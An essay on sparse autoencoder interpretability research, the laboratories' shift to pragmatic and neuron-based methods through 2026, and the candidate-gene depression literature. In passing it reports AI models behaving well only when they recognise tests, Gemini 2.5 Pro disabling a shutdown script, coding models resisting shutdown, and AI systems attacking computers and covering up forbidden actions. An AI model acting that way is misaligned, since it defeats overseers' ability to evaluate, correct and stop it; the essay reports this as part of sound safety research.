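Smith and colleagues mentioned a few other promising uses of SAEs, such as suggesting hypotheses about how two sets of texts differ and removing concepts from image generators. They were less impressed by a 2024 experiment in which SAEs beat baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. They thought regular expressions were a simple concept, of a kind SAEs probably capture easily.

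A clearer success came in October 2026, when *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* used SAE features to match mathematical statements in the proof language Lean with their counterparts in three others. On the paper's score, SAE features did better than the model's ordinary activations in all three cases, by 0.03 to 0.30, and better than comparing the text directly, by 0.15 to 0.17. On seven programming languages, however, comparing the text worked better than SAEs every time. SAEs may help most when two notations express the same idea in very different symbols.

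Anthropic also kept using SAEs. In June 2026 its interpretability team called them a valuable tool for studying worrying behaviour in its models. The team described looking for the features active in transcripts of such behaviour, but complained that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or word choice. It therefore tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversation turn before training the SAE.

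In the team's example, a model wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's top feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged that the new features gave a more complete description 77% of the time, although they were less useful for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten. The comparison was between two SAEs, so it doesn't show whether an investigator would do better with an SAE than by asking another language model to read the transcript.

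### Were the tasks fair?

Most of these tests start from a concept that someone has already chosen and labelled, which suits linear probes better than SAEs, which are meant to discover concepts. One reader of DeepMind's post suggested that the model might have its own concept, close to harmful intent but not identical. An SAE that correctly found the model's concept would still score worse than a probe trained on the labels. The reader proposed testing whether SAEs help predict what a model will do next.

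In a related objection, Marks argued that DeepMind had tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that this idea might be wrong even if an SAE perfectly divided a model's activations into understandable concepts. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, and wrote that they were now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on their task. Marks also thought that when a plain classifier wins, it should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, since a probe used only as a classifier explains nothing.

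Neel Nanda replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would go beyond discovery and give a crisp, complete list of a model's concepts, which ought to include something useful for detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been content if SAEs had performed almost as well as linear probes, but thought the size of the gap meant that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. This seems a fair answer to anyone who wanted SAEs for enumerative safety, which depends on listing everything, but a much weaker one to someone who only wants ideas about where to look. Even then, a method that uses labels will probably be better for testing those ideas.

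Goodfire, a company that works on SAEs, objected that the tests had mostly used clean labels and data that changed little. It said they might therefore underestimate how well SAEs perform in real use. This objection doesn't fit well with the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, who deliberately corrupted labels and changed the test data. But their conditions were artificial, and a company's own data might be messy in other ways.

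### Why DeepMind changed course

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They found their own results disheartening but insufficient on their own to justify the decision, since any one task might be a bad match for SAEs. They also considered other failures in probing, steering and unlearning, and known defects such as feature absorption. They were most worried by how few good results there were. If SAEs were a big step forward, they wrote, "it should not be so hard" to find convincing cases where SAEs beat baselines.

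A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak evidence can add up in this way. Suppose that a major advance would beat simple methods on half of the tasks that seem to suit it, and a minor tool on a tenth of them. A single failure is then 1.8 times as likely for the minor tool (0.9 against 0.5), which is hardly decisive. Four independent failures are about ten times as likely:

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^4\approx 10.5$$

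The failures were not fully independent, because DeepMind's experiments, *AxBench* and the main experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues all used Gemma Scope, DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. A defect in Gemma Scope could have affected all of them. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from another group, so such a defect is unlikely to fully explain the failures.

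The team also speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. It thought the large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed like they might transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked unlikely. The experiments show that SAEs were doing less than people had hoped, but they don't show what other work would have achieved, so they only partly support this judgement.

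Smith and colleagues moved towards other work, which the team later called pragmatic interpretability, but still planned to use SAEs for tasks such as debugging. They said they might return to SAE research if someone made significant progress on the main defects. They advised others to spend much less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out what limits SAEs in practical tasks.

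Many of the people who tested SAEs had also developed them. Smith's team had built Gemma Scope and two of the SAE designs. Two of its members, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and a third, Arthur Conmy, co-wrote the unlearning study. Nanda and Conmy both worked on *SAEBench*. Their negative findings are more convincing because they had good reason to want SAEs to succeed and knew how to get good results from them. The Stanford researchers behind *AxBench*, by contrast, were promoting their own method, though they took Nanda's advice on choosing SAE features. MATS, the programme that had brought many newcomers into interpretability, supported much of the work that questioned the field's most popular method, including the unlearning study, *SAEBench* and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues.

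## What laboratories turned to after the negative results

DeepMind retreated from SAEs in March 2025, just before a public argument about interpretability as a whole. In April Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for much more interpretability work in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described a race between understanding AI systems and making them more powerful, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. In May Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the case against in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that neural networks were probably too complex for anyone to explain from the smallest parts upwards. In August Chris Potts of Stanford published a reply to sceptics. Potts had helped write *AxBench*, in which SAEs steered much worse than prompting, so a researcher could evidently accept bad results for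 one method and still defend the field.

Meanwhile, the leaders of interpretability teams had to decide what to work on. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast that September, reported that Nanda no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking, and considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

### DeepMind's new rules

Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained their change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. They dropped the aim of completely reverse engineering networks in favour of working directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can.

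Nanda and colleagues were partly responding to new opportunities, since models had become capable enough for researchers to study behaviour that had previously been hypothetical. But they also wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability, their own and other people's, and that most existing techniques struggled with large models, long written reasoning and AI agents.

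Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and later thought it had made significant tactical errors, mainly by measuring progress with sparsity and reconstruction error. The team felt it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could give an understandable account of any activation. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody expected one, and the team could not tell from a somewhat smaller error what an SAE could do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalled that things changed when the team started asking what it could do with the technique.

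This is one of the few first-hand explanations of why the comparisons came late. The team had a new approach to promote by then, which may have made its old one seem more aimless than it had at the time. But the explanation fits the papers from 2024, when the same team justified a new SAE design largely by its reconstruction error.

The proposed remedy is a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. It is similar to what Smith and colleagues had called a downstream task, but it must also have a plausible link to safety, because a finding can be true but unimportant. Nanda and colleagues suggest asking whether success on the task would change one's mind about the larger goal. A proxy task can be as simple as predicting that a certain intervention will have a certain effect, so requiring one doesn't exclude research aimed at understanding.

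The team still lets researchers follow their curiosity, but aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. A researcher who hasn't found a proxy task by then may extend the time once. Under this rule, SAEs would have had a practical test after about a month, whereas the team worked on them for most of a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since training SAEs on large models is slow and the team accepts longer limits for slow experiments. Even so, much of the delay in 2024 doesn't seem to have come from slow experiments.

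The other rule is to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop something complicated only if they fail. Nanda and colleagues had noticed that interpretability researchers, including themselves, strongly preferred fancy techniques.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and on one that described a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activations as it worked:

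$$\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{x}_{\text{test}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{real}},\qquad \mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

Here α sets the strength of the change. With the adjustment, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction, although Nanda and colleagues would have expected them to make it easier to steer a model away from such an abstract concept. They caution that the vector might contain some concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused part of the rise, but they doubt that this happened.

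In another case, the team studied a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning and changing its prompt, without access to its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when a message told it that asking for the next problem would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team found from its reasoning that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation doesn't cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this clarification.

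The team has not abandoned SAEs. Nanda said that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but work less well than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Nanda and colleagues mention one counterexample, a study in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though not when all the data was in English.

### What the rules might miss

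A proxy task can stop measuring what researchers care about, especially if they optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that only catches a model writing something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. They advise researchers to look for flaws in their own proxy tasks regularly and replace those that no longer track the goal.

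The Sonnet 4.5 case shows how hard it can be to notice that a proxy has failed. Anthropic used tests as a proxy for misalignment, and they failed because the model recognised that it was being tested. The team became suspicious because the measured rate of misalignment had dropped to zero, whereas a drop to 4% might have been mistaken for an improvement.

Richard Ngo, who had defended exploratory work against Segerie in 2023, raised another objection in the comments. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. He worried that asking for a practical benefit within ten years steers people away from important science, and that younger researchers might give up on fundamental progress without knowing what they had given up. One reply was that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Another was that open-ended curiosity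 had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

Nanda and colleagues had anticipated this objection and thought it might be right. They disagreed among themselves about how much undirected work the field needs, but believed it already had too much, because this is the work many researchers enjoy most. They described this as an impression and said they found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. The historical examples also don't count much against testing. Newton's and Darwin's theories made claims that others could check, whatever their eventual use, and a proxy task can provide that kind of check.

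*AxBench* and the probing studies raise a related worry about which research survives. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability requires the extra work of dealing with a model's internals but has to compete with methods that don't. Projects then continue if they beat a baseline, whether or not they produced any understanding. This seems a real risk for methods meant to help people understand a model. It is less of a problem for an SAE promoted as a way to detect harmful requests, because the goal there is to beat cheaper detectors.

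Hendrycks also commented, thanking Nanda for changing course openly when most people do so quietly. Hendrycks thought the failure had been entirely foreseeable and blamed the community's "genius worship culture", particularly around Chris Olah. This was not hindsight, since Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. But Hendrycks offered no measurements of Olah's influence, and predicting the failure does not explain why others backed the method.

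### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic announced its own change a year later, on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically worked towards the long-term goal of understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also studies how models think and generalise at different levels of abstraction.

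The first reasons Lindsey gives are new safety needs. One is that researchers may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If written reasoning shows less of a model's thinking, methods that inspect activations become more valuable.

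The number of incidents to investigate is also growing. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

The two laboratories moved in a similar direction but explained it differently. DeepMind emphasises disappointing results, whereas Lindsey leads with events outside the research programme. New needs may well be the true reason, since the team had called SAEs valuable for studying worrying behaviour as recently as June 2026. Other researchers have a reason to stop using a method if a laboratory dropped it because it failed a test, but they can reasonably carry on with it if the laboratory stopped because something else became urgent.

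The two approaches had been converging for some time. Lindsey's small team had done the steering work that Nanda and colleagues used as their main example, and Lindsey read a draft of their post. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey prefers to explore a question freely and finds objective tasks useful mostly for validation at the end. They thought this worked because the team had unusually good research judgement and chose unexplored settings, and they didn't recommend it to most readers.

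### A new method with baselines

If the field had learned to test sooner, it should show in the papers that introduce new methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described one such method from Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to recover the vector from the description alone:

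$$\mathbf{x}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{description}\;\longrightarrow\;\hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

Training rewards both copies for making **x̂** close to **x**. As with an SAE, this objective doesn't require the explanation to be true. The two models could in principle learn a private code that looks like English, or include plausible statements that have little to do with the activation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the describing model can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement.

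The first paper already included a practical comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data, whereas investigators in the earlier auditing game could search that data for the hidden objective. The team had also used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found signs that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They corroborated such findings with other methods.

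Subhash Kantamneni, the paper's corresponding author, had led the 2025 study in which SAE probes looked good until the team built stronger baselines. A developer's own comparison can still make the new method look better than it is, so an outside group's attempt to beat this one would be useful. Even so, the paper compared its method with alternatives on a practical task from the start, which the two founding SAE papers had not done.

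### Was the evidence for superposition a mistake?

The next large claim came from Nick Cammarata, one of the people who found the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argues that its author and other researchers misread that evidence. If so, researchers may not need to train an SAE before studying a network, because the neurons themselves are understandable.

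The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. On this reading, the neuron has one meaning, and earlier researchers described it at the wrong level.

The other example was the car feature that seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata found it in 2019 and took it as a sign that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons meant for other things. This would be useful only if a later neuron could recover the car. For example, if a car set four dog neurons to 1 each, while a dog usually set just one of them to 1, a later neuron that added up all four and fired above 3 would detect cars and ignore dogs. Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1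 uses the combination in this way. *Zoom In* showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other published example.

Cammarata argues that InceptionV1's last layer was so hard to interpret because the architecture made the later layers overflow, and that poor tools made the result look worse. Engineers have since changed network designs to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata applied such changes to InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

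Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the smallest ones should be the most confusing. Cammarata found instead that the smallest networks used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is a good test because the results could have supported the superposition hypothesis.

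Work on redesigned networks depends on someone judging which neurons are easy to interpret, and people are good at finding explanations. It also can't directly show what was happening in the original network. Cammarata therefore retrained the original architecture and followed its least understandable neurons as they developed. Over time, they seemed to start responding to things related to what they already detected. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation and gives the example of a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

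The example also shows that such a claim is hard to disprove. "Iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated until one knows the history, and a determined researcher could probably find a path between many pairs of concepts. The idea would be easier to test if someone predicted a neuron's later meanings from its early ones.

The essay also leaves some reason to expect neurons with several meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* still shows that superposition can arise in very small networks. Bricken and colleagues found neurons with several meanings in models without superposition, which supports Cammarata's point that such neurons are poor evidence of superposition. But in Bricken and colleagues' explanation, the meanings that share a neuron need not be related.

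Cammarata's evidence on language models is more preliminary. In audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, Cammarata split each neuron's activity into a positive and a negative half and estimated that roughly 90% of these halves had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study had scored 0 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

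Part of the difference comes from better tools. An automated tool listed several unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the Titanic, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Part of the difference also comes from definitions. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how much weak activity to include. For example, the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

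MIT Technology Review found one researcher who called the essay a major moment in scientific history, but Potts thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That figure seems hard to measure precisely, but Hilton's point is compatible with many of Cammarata's observations, since someone can understand a model's individual parts without understanding what they do together.

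### Testing neurons in language models

On 10 November, Goodfire published more systematic results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It follows up the company's earlier work, and Cammarata is a co-author.

The team first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Bricken and colleagues had judged neurons on weak as well as strong activations. If the model hardly uses the weak ones, ignoring them is more reasonable than it looked in 2023.

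For comparison, Huben and colleagues' SAE reconstruction of one layer raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 15%:

$$\frac{\ln 40}{\ln 25}\approx 1.15$$

The models are very different and SAEs have improved since, so this can't show that neurons are better. An average loss may also hide larger damage on rare inputs, including those that matter most for safety.

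AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since text that activates a chess neuron, for example, looks very different from random web pages. Heap and colleagues had also found that features from networks with random weights can be easy to describe, so repeating the test on such a network would show how much of the 95% depends on training.

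A harder test asked the judge model to simulate a neuron's strong activity token by token. The team removed the neuron, inserted the simulated activity, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. If *L* is the model's loss, the score is roughly

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{best possible}}}$$

The simulations recovered 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Both results require descriptions that correctly identify what a neuron responds to, and the simulation also checks that the neuron's response affects the model. Tigges and colleagues concluded that most neurons have one function, or one that matters far more than the rest, but accepted that some have several.

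Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached a similar view by interpreting what neurons add to the rest of the model (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the strength of its activity, to the information passing through the network. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated things, but in both cases it adds "John".

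Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also found that changing a fact stored in a model usually means altering many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

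The practical tests appeared on the same day, 23 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons in openly available models to detect harmful text and to steer the models. An AI agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and their effects on the output. This required no new training or labelled examples.

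The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done badly against trained classifiers. Falling short of classifiers matters less for neurons because they come with the model, whereas an SAE has to be trained. Neurons are a poor replacement for a trained probe, but an obvious first choice when there are no labels to train one.

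Neurons did better at steering, where they roughly matched trained methods. But in *AxBench*, prompting beat every trained method by a wide margin, so matching them is not a very high standard. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour trained into a model. In another case study, most of the unlearning methods Shone and Dunlap examined appeared to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at neurons helped explain how.

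Companies do not publish the architectures of their strongest models, so it is unclear how far these results apply to those models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised this problem in reply to Goodfire, but thought it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to transfer.

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

Commercial interest came before most of these tests. In summer 2026, OpenAI was trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, a startup backed by Anthropic, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly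 interested in Cammarata's work during the talks about a purchase or partnership.

The arrangement OpenAI announced on 16 November was more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, that would work inside OpenAI to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Evaluating alignment doesn't commit Goodfire to any one method, so the partnership is not strong evidence that OpenAI expects neuron-based research to succeed. The price OpenAI considered is better evidence that an interpretability company could attract a lot of money while researchers still disagreed about its most discussed claim. But a buyer would get Goodfire's staff and products as well as Cammarata's ideas, and the reports don't show how much of the value lay in the ideas.

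OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which puts Goodfire in an awkward position as an independent assessor. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### How soon the tests came

The first SAE papers appeared in September and October 2023, and larger comparisons with simple methods followed about 15 to 18 months later. Shone and Dunlap published their practical tests of neurons less than two months after Cammarata's essay. The summary at the top of their post included the less favorable result that trained classifiers were usually better at detection.

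Researchers may have partly learned from experience, since by 2026 they had the SAE comparisons as an example and knew which simple methods to include. But neurons are also much easier to test, because there is nothing to train and AI agents can now choose neurons, write descriptions and run experiments that would have taken people weeks in 2023.

The two intervals are also not quite comparable. Shone and Dunlap do not present their work as a response to Cammarata, and a project of that size may well have begun before the essay came out. Researchers had also never entirely stopped studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had reported that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control how a model matches verbs to their subjects. The wait for practical tests was longer than two months if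 measured from that paper.

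## Candidate genes: a literature that grew for two decades

SAEs are too new for anyone to know how long researchers will keep relying on them after the disappointing tests of 2025. Human genetics has a longer record. From the early 1990s, researchers looking for the genes behind depression usually ran candidate gene studies, testing one gene at a time, chosen in advance because its biology seemed relevant. By 2013, a search for work on depression and genetic associations returned over 1,500 articles, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, many of them several times, and few groups agreed with one another.

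### Why one gene at a time made sense

Studies of twins suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression, so researchers had reason to look for the genes involved. In a candidate gene study, researchers pick a place in the genome where people differ, find out which version each participant carries, and check whether one version is more common among people with the disorder. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* (Sallis, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2018) explains that researchers choose the place because they already know of a plausible biological mechanism. Having a mechanism in mind made a positive result easy to believe, even from a small sample.

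Candidate gene studies were also affordable. In the 1990s nobody had a cheap way to read variants across the whole genome, but many laboratories could measure one or two. A group that had already collected blood samples and questionnaires for another purpose could add a gene to its analysis without recruiting new participants.

The most popular candidate was 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that comes in a short and a long version. It helps control the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes the chemical messenger serotonin from the gap between brain cells. The most widely prescribed antidepressants block this protein, which made its gene a prime suspect in depression, as the US National Institute of Mental Health explained in *Much Touted “Depression Risk Gene” May Not Add to Risk After All*. Researchers could also easily tell the two versions apart by length with the methods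 of the time.

In 1996 Klaus-Peter Lesch and colleagues reported that cells with the short version make less of the transporter. In two samples totalling 505 people, the variant accounted for 3–4% of the variation in anxiety-related personality traits. Later brain-imaging studies linked the short version to stronger responses in the amygdala, a region involved in fear (Åslund and Nilsson, 2018, *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences*). The biological explanation ruled out less than it appeared to, even though the evidence seemed to fit together well. Antidepressants work by blocking the transporter, so someone could just as easily have predicted that making less of it would protect people from depression.

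### The gene and stress

Attempts to link 5-HTTLPR directly to depression gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered a possible explanation. They had followed a group of New Zealanders (847, according to *Depression research*, a 2010 review) and found that stressful events, such as losing a job or getting divorced, raised the risk of depression more in people with the short version of 5-HTTLPR. This is a gene-by-environment interaction, in which a gene's effect depends on circumstances. If it was real, earlier studies might have failed to find a consistent link because they had ignored stress.

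The paper became one of the most influential in psychiatric genetics. The Hastings Center's *A Decade’s Worth of Gene-Environment Interaction Studies, in Hindsight* counted over 7,000 citations of it and a related paper by the same team, compared with about 9,500 for Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA. Some researchers proposed selling the public a test for the variant. Kathleen Merikangas, an epidemiologist at NIMH, later complained that the finding had been published to great acclaim before anyone replicated it. In HealthDay's *Study Refutes Depression Gene Finding*, she added that geneticists had been sceptical from the beginning. According to the same report, mental health professionals had been less sceptical, perhaps because they had never seen such an interaction before.

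In *Interaction between the serotonin transporter gene (5-HTTLPR), stressful life events*, Risch, Herrell and colleagues (2009) combined the attempts at replication in a meta-analysis of 14 studies with 14,250 participants. For ten of the studies, with 10,943 participants, they obtained the original data and could analyse men and women separately. People who had been through stressful events were 41% more likely to have depression. The gene variant made no difference, either alone or in combination with stress.

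This did not settle the matter. Three later meta-analyses found the interaction after all, and then a large collaboration failed to find it. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews from 2022, sets the four side by side:

| Meta-analysis | Studies | People | Result for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karg and colleagues, 2011 | 54 | 40,749 | *p* = 0.00002 |
| Sharpley and colleagues, 2014 | 81 | 55,269 | *p* = 0.0000009 |
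| Bleys and colleagues, 2018 | 51 | 51,449 | odds ratio 1.18 (1.09 to 1.28) |
| Culverhouse and colleagues, 2018 | new analyses of original data | 21,135 in the main analysis | odds ratio 1.05 (0.91 to 1.21) |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the short version doesn't change the effect of stress. The brackets give the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

### How the meta-analyses could disagree

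The meta-analyses disagreed mainly because they pooled different studies. Karg's team counted 56 studies of the question. Risch and colleagues had included 14 of them, and another null meta-analysis, by Marcus Munafò and colleagues, had included five. Munafò's team had found 15 suitable studies but couldn't get the necessary data for ten of them. When Karg's team applied its own statistical method to the studies in the two earlier meta-analyses, it found no significant interaction either (*p* = 0.11 and *p* = 0.16), so the choice of studies explained the difference. Critics had already pointed out that Risch and colleagues' selection contained a disproportionate number of failed replications.

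Karg's team also defined stress much more broadly. Risch and colleagues had included only studies of stressful life events, as in the best-known part of the 2003 paper, but Karg's team added studies of childhood maltreatment and of people with specific medical conditions, such as stroke, Parkinson's disease or a broken hip. The evidence was strong in these two added groups. For stressful life events it was marginal (*p* = 0.033), and leaving out any one of several studies made it non-significant. The two meta-analyses therefore disagreed less about stressful life events than their conclusions suggest.

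Another difficulty is that Karg's team combined significance levels instead of effect sizes, because the studies had measured such different things. It converted each study's *p*-value into a score *Z*, which is positive if the short version made people more sensitive to stress and negative if it made them less so. It then weighted each score by the study's sample size *w*:

$$Z=\frac{\sum_i w_i Z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

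If nine equally large studies each have a *Z* of 1, which is far from significant, their combined score is 9/3 = 3, for a one-sided *p* of about 0.001. If researchers had also run another nine studies with a *Z* of −1 but never published them, including those would bring the combined score to zero. A tiny *p*-value from this method can therefore reflect either a real effect of unknown size or a failure to publish disappointing results.

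The 54 studies give some reason to suspect that null results went unpublished. The three largest, with 11,752 people between them, found nothing, and Karg's team entered each of them as exactly no effect. The smallest, of 23 people with hip fractures, found a significant effect. Researchers can easily abandon a small study that finds nothing, but they usually publish a large one whatever it finds. Defenders of the interaction explained the pattern differently, arguing that large studies tend to measure stress badly.

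To get around both problems, Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues published their plan in *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression* (2013) before doing the analysis. They invited research groups to contribute original data, so the outcome depended less on which results had reached a journal. The datasets included 38,802 people. The team found no interaction in the main analysis or in versions with other measures of stress and depression, and concluded that any effect must be modest and "not broadly generalisable".

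The ranges reported by Bleys's and Culverhouse's teams both include an odds ratio of about 1.1 or 1.2, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. But Bleys's team found that the published studies differed from one another by considerably more than chance would explain, while the datasets in the Culverhouse team's main analysis did not differ by more than chance. Some of the disagreement in the literature probably came from what researchers had chosen to analyse and report.

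### Which results reached print

Geneticists knew early on that most associations did not hold up. In 2002 Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed over 600 reported associations between common gene variants and disease. Only six of the 166 that had been studied at least three times had replicated consistently.

Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller showed in 2011 that interaction studies had a similar problem. They reviewed all 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and environments in psychiatry from 2000 to 2009. Of the results that tested a new hypothesis, 96% were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate an earlier one. The rates should have been much closer if journals had published results regardless of outcome and both kinds of study had been equally able to detect an effect. A null result may be easier to publish when it challenges a well-known interaction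 than when it concerns a new one. Even the 27% may be too high, because the replications that found nothing had larger samples than those that succeeded.

The median study in the review had 345 participants. By 2018 geneticists had a good idea of how small the real effects were. The strongest single signal in a study of 480,359 people had an odds ratio of 1.044, and detecting it with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold would take about 34,100 people. For 80% power, the average test score has to be about 2.80. The score grows with the square root of the sample size, so 345 people would give an average of only

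$$2.80\times\sqrt{\frac{345}{34{,}100}}\approx 0.28$$

This corresponds to a power of about 6%. The test would be significant 5% of the time even if the effect did not exist, so a positive result would be almost no evidence that it does. Interactions are usually harder still to detect. Researchers in 2003 could reasonably hope for much larger effects, but that hope became harder to justify as the replications failed.

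### Eighteen genes in a very large sample

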